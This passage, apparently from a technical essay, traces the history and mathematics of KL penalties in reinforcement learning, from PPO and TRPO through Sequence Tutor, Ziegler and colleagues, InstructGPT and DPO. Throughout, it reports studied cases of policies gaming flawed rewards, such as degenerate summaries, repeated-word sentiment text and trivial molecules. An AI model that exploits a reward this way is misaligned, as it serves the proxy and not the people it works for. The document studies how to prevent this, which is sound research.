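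Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio outside the permitted range, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from going there. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that all the ratios equal 1 at the start of each batch, so clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step. The ratios in their experiments regularly went outside the range, although the average KL divergence stayed small in well-tuned runs. An action whose ratio has gone too far gets no gradient of its own to bring it back, and updates for other actions can push it further because they change the same parameters. According to *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), this is why PPO also needs measures such as early stopping or an adaptive learning rate. Clipping also loses the guarantee of improvement, since the clipped objective by itself is not generally a lower bound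 on the true improvement, as Ivanov (2019) notes in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

### The adaptive KL variant and the 2017 comparison

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues also tried a version of PPO that penalises KL divergence from the previous policy. The paper calls the penalty's coefficient β, but it is written λ here to distinguish it from the β of the reference penalty. After each update, the algorithm measures the average divergence, then halves λ if the divergence is below two thirds of a target and doubles λ if it is more than one and a half times the target. With a target of 0.01 nats, a divergence of 0.005 nats would halve λ for the next update, and a divergence of 0.02 nats would double it.

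The team compared these options on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds on each. They rescaled the rewards so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

| Limit on each update | Best setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target of 0.01 nats | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | coefficient of 3 | 0.72 |

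The negative score comes from one task, the half-cheetah, where training without a limit ended far below the random policy. All ten settings with a limit scored between 0.62 and 0.82, so in this setup having a limit mattered much more than which limit was used. The ranking among the limits is less certain, since each score averages only 21 runs. Engstrom and colleagues later found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from details of its code, such as rescaled rewards and a declining learning rate, rather than from clipping.

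The comparison shows that limiting updates helps an optimiser obtain more of whatever reward it is given. None of this is evidence about reward hacking, because the team scored the policies with the same reward they trained them on. A policy that exploited a flaw in that reward would have counted as a success.

### An estimate outside its range

The argument for limiting each update is still analogous to the argument for staying near a reference. The surrogate objective and a reward model are both estimates that are accurate near the data behind them and unreliable further away. Maximising either without restraint leads to policies whose estimated performance is too high, and KL divergence roughly indicates how far to trust the estimate.

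The TRPO paper by Schulman and colleagues discusses an even closer parallel, a 2014 method by Levine and Abbeel. That method learns a model of how a robot moves and uses a KL constraint to keep the policy where the model is valid. The argument for the reference penalty is nearly the same, with a reward model in place of the movement model. But Schulman and colleagues cite the method as a contrast, because TRPO doesn't learn a movement model.

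The analogy between PPO's surrogate and a reward model fails after the update, because PPO discards the surrogate and collects new data with the new policy. If the update was a mistake, the reward drops and the next advantage estimates reflect it. A badly damaged policy may not recover, which is why the size of the update matters, but the surrogate's error does not carry over into the next estimate. A reward model, however, normally stays fixed during training. If it overrates garbled text, it will do so in the next batch too, and the last update will still look like an improvement.

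The theorem behind TRPO guarantees improvement only in the expected value of the reward the algorithm receives. When that reward is a proxy, the true reward may not rise with it. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved the stronger result that an idealised TRPO with exact advantages converges to the optimal policy. If the reward model is flawed, the optimal policy is the one that the model scores highest, which may well be a hack.

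### Small steps add up

The previous policy moves along with the training, so a limit on each step doesn't limit the whole journey. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic in the change $\Delta\theta$ to the policy's parameters:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher matrix, captures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. Doubling a change therefore quadruples the divergence. An update of about 0.02 nats is realistic, since that was the size of PPO's first update on the task of controlling a hopping robot. If ten such updates all point in the same direction, the total change is ten times as large and the divergence a hundred times as large, so the policy ends up about 2 nats from where it started, not 0.2. The total would be about 0.2 nats only if the updates were at right angles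 to one another. A fixed reward model tends to push the same way at each update, so the steps are likely to line up at least in part. Gao and colleagues observed this kind of growth in language models: without a reference penalty, the divergence from the initial policy rose roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The earlier example with three possible answers shows where this can lead. The hack there starts at 0.1% of answers and has a high proxy reward but a very low true one. Neu and colleagues show that the idealised TRPO update, with a penalty of strength λ, has the solution

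$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{A_{\pi_k}(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Each update applies the same reweighting as the reference penalty, but starts from the previous policy. With λ = 10, no update in the example moves the policy by more than 0.008 nats, which is within the limit of 0.01 from the TRPO experiments. Ten updates produce the same policy as a reference penalty with β = 1, and that policy was better than the reference. Twenty produce the policy for β = 0.5, which was worse than the reference because the hack made up 20% of its answers. After 40 updates, the hack makes up 96% of answers and the expected true reward is −4.78.

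The sizes of those 40 updates sum to only about 0.14 nats, but the final policy is 6.55 nats from the reference. The proxy reward rises at every update, as the theory guarantees. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the policy would have stopped where it was after ten updates, however long training continued.

Clipping does not prevent this either. With ε = 0.2, it removes the incentive to multiply a token's probability by more than 1.2 in one update, but a token that starts at 0.1% and grows by that factor each time passes 50% after 35 updates. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments with PPO and no reference penalty, and their policies still overoptimised. They note, however, that PPO's limit indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy.

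A fixed reference can hold a policy back when the reward is right. Neu and colleagues tested several algorithms in a grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200 at different distances from the start. The methods whose reference moved sometimes found the path to the largest reward, but the method with a fixed reference and a fixed penalty never did, at any penalty strength they tried. Its reference was a policy that moved at random, a much worse starting point than an SFT model, so the result is weak evidence of how much a fixed reference would hold back a language model. The same constraint that kept this method from the largest reward would also keep a policy from a distant hack.

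### How the two limits became confused

In training from human feedback, PPO usually optimises a reward that already includes the reference penalty, so the same run limits both how far each update moves the policy and how far the policy drifts from the reference. At the first update, the previous policy and the reference policy are both the SFT model. After that, the previous policy changes with each update while the reference stays fixed. "PPO with a KL penalty" can therefore mean a limit on each update, a penalty for leaving the SFT model, or both.

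The two KL terms also run in opposite directions. TRPO and PPO use KL(previous ‖ new), an average over the actions of the policy that collected the data. The reference penalty uses KL(policy ‖ reference), an average over what the trained policy writes. For a small update the two directions give almost the same number, so the choice hardly matters inside a trust region, but it matters a great deal far from the reference. In the earlier table of summaries, the garbled response raised KL(policy ‖ reference) sharply but barely affected KL(reference ‖ policy). Replacing the previous policy with the SFT model in PPO's formula would thus give a penalty that mainly discourages dropping the SFT model's usual answers, and only indirectly discourages adding bad ones.

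Recent papers still blur these distinctions. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives a "PPO-style" objective with the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the original. It also groups clipping with InstructGPT's KL penalty as ways to stabilize training. This is reasonable if stability is the only concern, but it leaves out that the KL penalty is also meant to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

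TRPO's theory does not justify keeping a policy near its SFT model throughout training. Researchers still use the theory to justify limits on updates, as *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) does for language-model agents, and such limits have had a revival in 2026. But the proof requires measuring distance from the policy that collected the data. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) states that constraining the policy towards any other one generally breaks the guarantee, so it keeps the usual trust region alongside its additional one. After the first update, the SFT model is no longer the policy that collected the data, so the case for staying near it has to rest on the reward model's errors or on some other benefit of the SFT model.

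## The penalty towards a fixed reference, from 2017 to InstructGPT

The penalty towards a fixed reference grew out of research on generating music, dialogue and summaries, largely apart from the work on trust regions. Its first users expected it to serve several purposes, including guarding against a faulty reward. By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers named only that purpose.

### Text metrics as rewards

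A summariser usually learns to predict human-written summaries word by word. Researchers often judge its output with ROUGE, which scores how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. This score isn't a differentiable function of the model's parameters, so gradient descent can't maximise it directly, but reinforcement learning can because it needs only a score for each output.

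Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarize news articles. For each article, they sampled one summary from the model and produced another by taking the most probable word at every step. Training made the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE score was higher than the other summary's, and less likely if it was lower. People then rated the summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

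| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone gave the highest ROUGE score and the least readable summaries. One summary of a report on a Formula 1 race opened with near-copies of the article's sentences and ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary. Paulus and colleagues concluded that optimising a single metric in this way "can be detrimental to the model quality".

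ROUGE is a fixed formula with no training data, but it still tracks quality better on some texts than on others. Stiennon and colleagues later found that ROUGE agreed with human judges on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their supervised model. For summaries from a policy trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. So premise 1 applies to ROUGE, as it did to average speed in the traffic simulator.

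The remedy in 2017 was to mix two losses:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}$$

$L_{\text{ML}}$ is the supervised loss on human-written summaries, and γ was set to 0.9984, partly to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that a language model captures readability better than word overlap does. Their supervised loss resembles the later KL penalty but takes the divergence in the opposite direction, since it equals KL(human text ‖ policy) up to a constant. It penalises the policy for making human summaries unlikely, whereas the later penalty acts on what the policy writes. The supervised loss also requires a human-written summary for every article.

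### Hand-written rules for melodies

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), presented at a conference in 2017, used a KL penalty towards a fixed model to improve computer-generated melodies. The team first trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The team then wrote rewards based on a composition textbook, for example for staying in key or repeating a motif, and subtracted 100 points whenever a note repeated too often. They regarded these rules as an incomplete measure of a good melody.

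A frozen copy of the original network served as the reference policy $p$. The new network maximised

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

Multiplying by $c$ turns this into the objective from the earlier sections, with $c$ in the place of β. The penalty has two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln p] + H(\pi)$$

The first part favours outputs that are likely under the reference. The second is the policy's entropy, which increases as the policy spreads its probability more evenly. Suppose two melodies earn the same reward, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With the first part alone, the best policy plays the first melody every time. Adding the entropy makes the best policy keep the reference's 60–40 split.

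Jaques and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. They wanted the network to retain what it had learned from real songs, they wanted varied output, and they warned that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". They didn't fully trust the data either, because it can contain biases, so the penalty was a compromise between following the data and maximizing the reward.

They also distinguished their fixed reference from the moving one in methods such as TRPO. Those methods still aim to maximize the original reward, so a designer who distrusts that reward needs a fixed reference.

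The method almost eliminated the repeated notes, and listeners significantly preferred its melodies to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone drifted much further from the reference. Its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the reference, roughly what they would have if all 38 possible actions were equally likely. But the listening test didn't include this network, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty itself made the melodies more pleasant.

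The paper's second experiment includes an early case of reward hacking. The team trained a network to write molecules as strings of characters, and rewarded valid molecules with drug-like properties. The network could exploit this reward by writing just "N", or a long chain of carbon atoms that scored unrealistically high on one property. The team then changed the reward to penalise strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data.

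Jaques and colleagues don't state whether the KL penalty was active when they noticed this. With the penalty and the revised reward, the network still favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Several scores improved, but an overall measure of drug-likeness, also part of the reward, fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They explained that simple strings are more likely to be valid and to score well, and that carbon is very likely under the reference. The penalty therefore did little to discourage carbon-heavy molecules.

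### Value estimates for actions nobody tried

The next use of the penalty came from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and can't try anything new. Many such algorithms learn a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. They train it towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the logged reward, $s'$ is the next state and γ is now the discount factor. The maximum covers every possible action, including actions that never occur in the log, and for those the estimate is a guess.

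Suppose the logged action in some state is worth 5, and ten untried actions are each worth 3. If the estimates for the untried actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.1 on average. The algorithm then prefers an action worth 3 to one worth 5. The mistake also spreads, because the inflated value enters the target for the preceding state.

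Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot using the same algorithm and the same data. One agent chose the actions that produced the data, while the other learned only from the log and did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps by an expert controller soon learned to choose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

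An agent that can act in its environment will try an action it overrates, receive less reward than it expected and correct its estimate. An offline agent gets no new data to correct the error, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out. Errors in a frozen reward model also go uncorrected, so offline learning is a closer parallel to training from human feedback than PPO's surrogate objective is.

Their remedy was to keep the agent's actions close to those in the log. A second network learned to propose actions like those in the data, and the agent chose the proposal with the highest estimated value. They proved that, in deterministic environments, a simplified version of this method produces a policy at least as good as the one that generated the data, starting from any state in the log. That guarantee doesn't apply to reward models, because a log contains the rewards actually received, while a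 reward model can be wrong even about outputs that people have compared.

### Dialogue from logged conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, combined the two lines of work. They wanted a chatbot to learn from people's reactions, but if it learned live, it could have picked up offensive behaviour before anyone had tested it. They therefore put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They rewarded signs that a person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, longer messages and the number of times the person typed "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, and noted that it could easily exploit this reward.

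Overestimation is a serious problem here because the model chooses among 20,000 words at each step. With 20,000 untried actions instead of the ten in the example above, the highest estimate would be about 11. The team added a KL penalty towards a pretrained dialogue model because it favours actions that are "realistic, and likely to be in the batch". They gave two more reasons for the penalty. Dialogue models tend to collapse into a few stock replies, which the entropy part of the penalty counteracts. Also, nobody knows the true reward for a conversation, so maximising a stand-in can make conversations worse.

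Ninety crowdworkers talked to the resulting chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The three chatbots trained with the penalty received total scores between 13.98 and 14.67, while the three trained without it received between 10.58 and 11.91. One chatbot trained without the penalty asked a question in every reply and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite.

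However, people rated the models trained with the penalty no better in quality than the pretrained model, although these models did draw more of the rewarded reactions. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to rewards that captured only part of what makes a conversation good. The penalty had prevented most of the damage from optimising those rewards, but it couldn't make up for the qualities they didn't measure.

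The result for the lowest-scoring chatbot also bears on premise 3, the assumption that the estimates are accurate for the reference's likely outputs. This chatbot used an adaptation of Fujimoto and colleagues' method, which sampled words from the pretrained model and chose the one with the highest estimated value. Its choices stayed within the reference's samples, but the value network had drifted so far during training that its estimates for ordinary language were no longer realistic.

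The pretrained model also wasn't the source of all the logged replies, which came from dozens of models with different designs and training data. The team tried averaging several models to get a reference closer to the log. This scored 14.44, compared with 14.67 for the same method with a single reference, so the mismatch made no clear difference in this experiment.

*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a further test with 80 users. It combines the KL penalty with a second safeguard, a pessimistic estimate of value wherever the data leave it uncertain. Pessimism addresses errors in the estimate directly, whereas the penalty only makes the policy less likely to choose actions where they occur.

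### Three purposes in one term

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) brought the penalty to the kind of training that led to InstructGPT, and credited both the music and the dialogue work for it. The OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team then rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's outputs, which makes values of β easier to compare.

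The paper lists three purposes for the penalty. The penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus", it keeps the policy from straying too far from "the range where r is valid" (r is the reward model), and in the style tasks it is "an important part of the task definition".

Only the second purpose is the classic argument. The third has a different basis. The team had labelers judge style and deliberately left coherence and relevance out of the reward, relying on the penalty towards the reference to keep the text coherent and on topic. They would therefore have needed the penalty even if the reward model had predicted every labeler's choice perfectly.

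To study the method under controlled conditions, the team also replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and rewarded text that it rated as positive. Without the penalty, the policy continued quite different passages with the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" When the team tried an entropy bonus without a reference, the continuations varied more but were still gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Both policies scored about 8 on average, which means the classifier gave their text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

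Entropy alone therefore doesn't keep text sensible, so the part of the penalty that favours outputs likely under the reference must do so. The experiment can't distinguish between the penalty's other two purposes, though. The classifier may have scored gibberish too highly because it was trained only on reviews, which would be an error outside its valid range. Or the gibberish may really have sounded positive, and the reward didn't measure coherence.

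With the penalty in place, labelers preferred the continuations of a policy trained on only 5,000 human comparisons to the reference's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. For these tasks, at least, useful improvement did not require moving far from the reference (premise 5).

### Adjusting β towards a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary. With $K_t$ for the measured divergence from the reference and $K^*$ for the target, they computed the relative error and limited it to 20% in either direction:

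$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(K_t / K^* - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\big)$$

They then updated the coefficient:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. At 15 nats the error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. This is the largest increase a single adjustment allows, so doubling β takes about 35 adjustments.

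PPO's adaptive variant from 2017 also adjusts a coefficient to reach a target, but its target is the size of a single update. Here the target is the total divergence from the reference, which includes drift that builds up over many small updates. The team set the target at 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness, or about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token for a 24-token continuation. For the summaries, they instead used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

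A KL target gives more protection than a fixed β when the reward model greatly overrates an output that the reference rarely produces. If β is fixed, a large enough reward outweighs the penalty and the policy keeps producing that output, whereas a target makes β rise until the policy moves back towards the reference. Someone still has to choose the target, and the right choice depends on the true reward, as it does for β.

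The team also estimated the highest reward possible at each divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(reward/β), as in the formula for the optimal policy. After training on 2 million continuations, the policies were still well below this optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap. So two policies at the same distance from the reference can exploit the reward to very different degrees.

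### Fresh labels for a changing policy

Ziegler and colleagues' second remedy was to extend the range in which the reward model was valid. They kept sampling from the policy during training, sent the samples to labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times. Most of the new labels came early. The schedule was to collect a share $1-(1-t)^2$ of them by the time a fraction $t$ of training was complete, so three quarters had arrived by the halfway point.

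On summarisation, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels to one whose reward model had seen only the original model's outputs. In the paper's results table, the preference was 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. There was no clear difference on the style tasks, which the team suggested may need very little data. They also cautioned that training runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human labelers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

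Fresh labels address the cause of the problem by making the reward model more accurate on what the policy now writes, whereas the KL penalty leaves the reward model unchanged. But the summarisation runs all used the penalty, whether or not they had fresh labels, so comparing them doesn't show that labels could replace it.

Collecting labels continuously was also difficult in practice. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could stop the whole system, and the team often discovered poor labels only after training on them. They recommended alternating between collecting large batches of labels and training the policy with a frozen reward model, which Stiennon and colleagues did the following year. Within each round, the reward model again stays fixed while the policy changes.

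The team also tried to combine the reward model and the policy in one network, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation. The attempt failed because the reward model had at most 60,000 labelled examples, while the policy had 2 million training episodes.

### Two purposes, then one

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus that encourages exploration and prevents collapse into a single kind of output, and it stops the policy from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". The third purpose had disappeared because the task had changed. Labelers now judged summaries as a whole, including their coherence, so the reward already covered what the penalty had supplied in the style tasks.

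The 2022 InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, gives only one purpose for adding a penalty at each token, which is "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

| Work | Reference policy | Constraint | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | None | Supervised loss on human-written summaries | Readable text |
| Jaques and colleagues, music | Network trained on songs | KL penalty | Keeping what the network learned from data; variety; rewards that "cannot be fully trusted" |
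| Jaques and colleagues, dialogue | Pretrained dialogue model | KL penalty | Overestimated values; variety; realistic language |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Pretrained GPT-2, first fine-tuned on books for the style tasks | KL penalty, with β fixed or adjusted to a target | Entropy bonus; valid range of the reward model; part of the task definition |
| Stiennon and colleagues | SFT model | KL penalty | Entropy bonus; outputs like those the reward model has seen |
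| Ouyang and colleagues | SFT model | KL penalty, usually with a separate pretraining term | Overoptimisation of the reward model |

The penalty kept the same mathematical form from the music experiments onwards, so InstructGPT's penalty still contains the entropy part and still favours whatever the reference does well. A developer who removes the penalty because the reward model has become reliable would lose both of these effects as well.

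As worded, the surviving reason also fits the penalty only loosely. Stiennon and colleagues were concerned about distance from what the reward model had seen, but the penalty measures distance from the SFT model. Their labelers compared summaries from several sources, including the SFT model, the current policy and the people who wrote the posts. As later rounds added samples from newer policies, the reward model was trained on outputs further from the SFT model, yet the penalty for producing them stayed the same.

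High probability under the SFT model is also not a sign of quality in itself. When labelers compared two summaries from policies trained on human feedback, they preferred the one with the higher probability under the SFT model no more than half the time. The reward models agreed with the labelers on 62% of such pairs. The penalty is therefore a poor substitute for a reward model, though it can indicate where to trust one.

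### A different reference, and a separate term for lost abilities

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues mostly used the pretrained model as the reference, prompting it with "TL;DR:" after the text. It wrote fluent English but summarised poorly. Labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries to the pretrained model's 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 91% on news articles. The researchers also checked 30 of the pretrained model's summaries from each dataset and found only six accurate in each. Staying close to this model therefore protects against gibberish but not against false summaries.

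Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries and used the result as both the starting point and the reference. This makes premise 4, that the reference behaves acceptably, more plausible. It also leaves less for reinforcement learning to change, so a small divergence can achieve more. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT, with demonstrations in place of summaries.

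However, the InstructGPT reference was not entirely independent of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although it began to overfit after one, and picked the final version by its reward-model score. The effect was probably small, since choosing among a few versions of a model is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning.

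Training on human feedback also cost InstructGPT some of GPT-3's abilities. Its scores fell on reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD and DROP and on translation from French to English. Preserving what a model had learned from data was one of the original reasons for the penalty in the music experiments. For InstructGPT, the team gave this job to a separate term, which rewards the policy for assigning a high probability to text $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data:

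$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\ln \pi(z)\right]$$

Here γ sets the strength of the pretraining term. The objective has the same structure as the mixed loss from 2017, with general text in place of human-written summaries. The term reduced the drops in performance on all the tests, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labelers' preferences changed little. The name InstructGPT usually refers to the models trained with this term.

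Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler solution of raising β. This lowered the reward considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. The incomplete recovery is better evidence against a larger β than the lower reward, because a stronger penalty is bound to reduce the proxy reward. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference gave similar results, which suggests that the recovery wasn't incomplete just because the SFT model had already lost the abilities.

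A more likely explanation is that the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the two models only on the policy's own answers to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. If few of those prompts resemble a reading-comprehension test, the policy can get worse at such tests while the penalty hardly changes. The pretraining term trains the policy directly on a broad range of text.

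Textbooks have since treated preventing overoptimisation as the standard reason for the penalty. Lambert's textbook presents regularisation chiefly as a way to keep the policy from overoptimising the reward model, and Zhao's 2026 book also attributes the danger to the reward model's errors.

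## The constraint inside the loss: DPO

InstructGPT's KL penalty was a safeguard against a reward model that might be wrong. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the penalty as the basis for direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy by supervised learning on pairs of responses that people have already compared. The policy doesn't generate anything during training, so DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) mentions its use in Meta's Llama 3 and in OLMo, an open research model.

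### Turning the optimal policy around

The derivation starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. PPO starts from a reward and searches for the best policy. DPO treats the policy under training as if it were already optimal, and uses the formula to work out the reward for which that would be true.

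Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the loss that trains a reward model, $-\ln \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \ln Z(x)$, so it cancels, and the difference is $\beta h$, where

$$h = \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

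The DPO loss for one pair is therefore $-\ln \sigma(\beta h)$. Computing the margin $h$ takes only four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. The quantity $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward because it replaces a reward model's score.

Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes change the same parameters, so a step can widen the margin and still make the preferred response less likely. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$, the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong order, so a pair counts for less once the policy ranks it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

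DPO did well in its first tests. When the task was to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier itself. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose that β is 0.1 and the reference gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −20.

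| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin *h* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | −18 | −25 | 7 | 0.403 |
| Policy 2 | −22 | −30 | 8 | 0.371 |

Policy 2 has the lower loss, although it makes the preferred response about seven times less likely than the reference does. Its loss is lower because the probability of the rejected response fell by an even larger factor. Probabilities sum to 1, so the probability lost by these two responses has moved to other responses. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

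The probability lost in this example is tiny, since a log-probability of −20 is about two in a billion. Displacement still matters because a network that makes one response less likely usually does the same to similar ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually declined during training, and attributed this to the loss itself as well as the fixed dataset.

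### What the constraint constrains

Rafailov and colleagues say the KL constraint is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate and to keep its outputs diverse. DPO removes the reward model, so the first reason must be reinterpreted. The closest equivalent is that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the compared responses and may be wrong elsewhere. But this reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so if it overrates a response, the policy already produces that response too often, without any separate search for high scores.

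*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the common view that the KL constraint is "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. This is true only in a weak sense. Any policy that can produce the same responses as the reference is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for its own implicit reward. Optimality under a KL penalty therefore rules out none of these policies until the reward is fixed, and the preference pairs provide direct evidence only about the responses they contain.

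Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and people have compared only A and B.

| | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| B (rejected) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C (never compared) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.33 | 1.79 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same loss, but Policy 2 is more than five times as far from the reference. Policy 2 would be right if C deserved a reward 0.38 higher than A's, but nobody has judged C. PPO would sample C from the policy, score it with the reward model, and penalize the increase in its probability, but DPO does none of these things.

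β controls how large a margin corresponds to a given strength of preference. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.8$, which gives a margin of 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.39 nats at β = 1. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes β as the inverse temperature of a classifier. A larger β reduces the margin between the compared responses, but it places no direct limit on the policy's divergence from the reference.

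### Unanimous preferences

Even this control disappears when everyone prefers the same response. The loss $-\ln \sigma(\beta h)$ then keeps falling as the margin $h$ grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy therefore never produces the rejected response, however strong the penalty.

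Real datasets contain many unanimous pairs, partly because a pair with a single label is always unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A and three people judge the pair, all three will choose A about 51% of the time. In such cases, as Fisch and colleagues put it, β can slow the policy's approach to the degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final destination". Reducing the loss for one pair to 0.01 requires a margin of 46 nats at β = 0.1 and 4.6 nats at β = 1, and the gradient still pushes the margin upwards after that. In practice, training stops before the margin becomes infinite, so the learning rate and the number of steps also constrain the policy.

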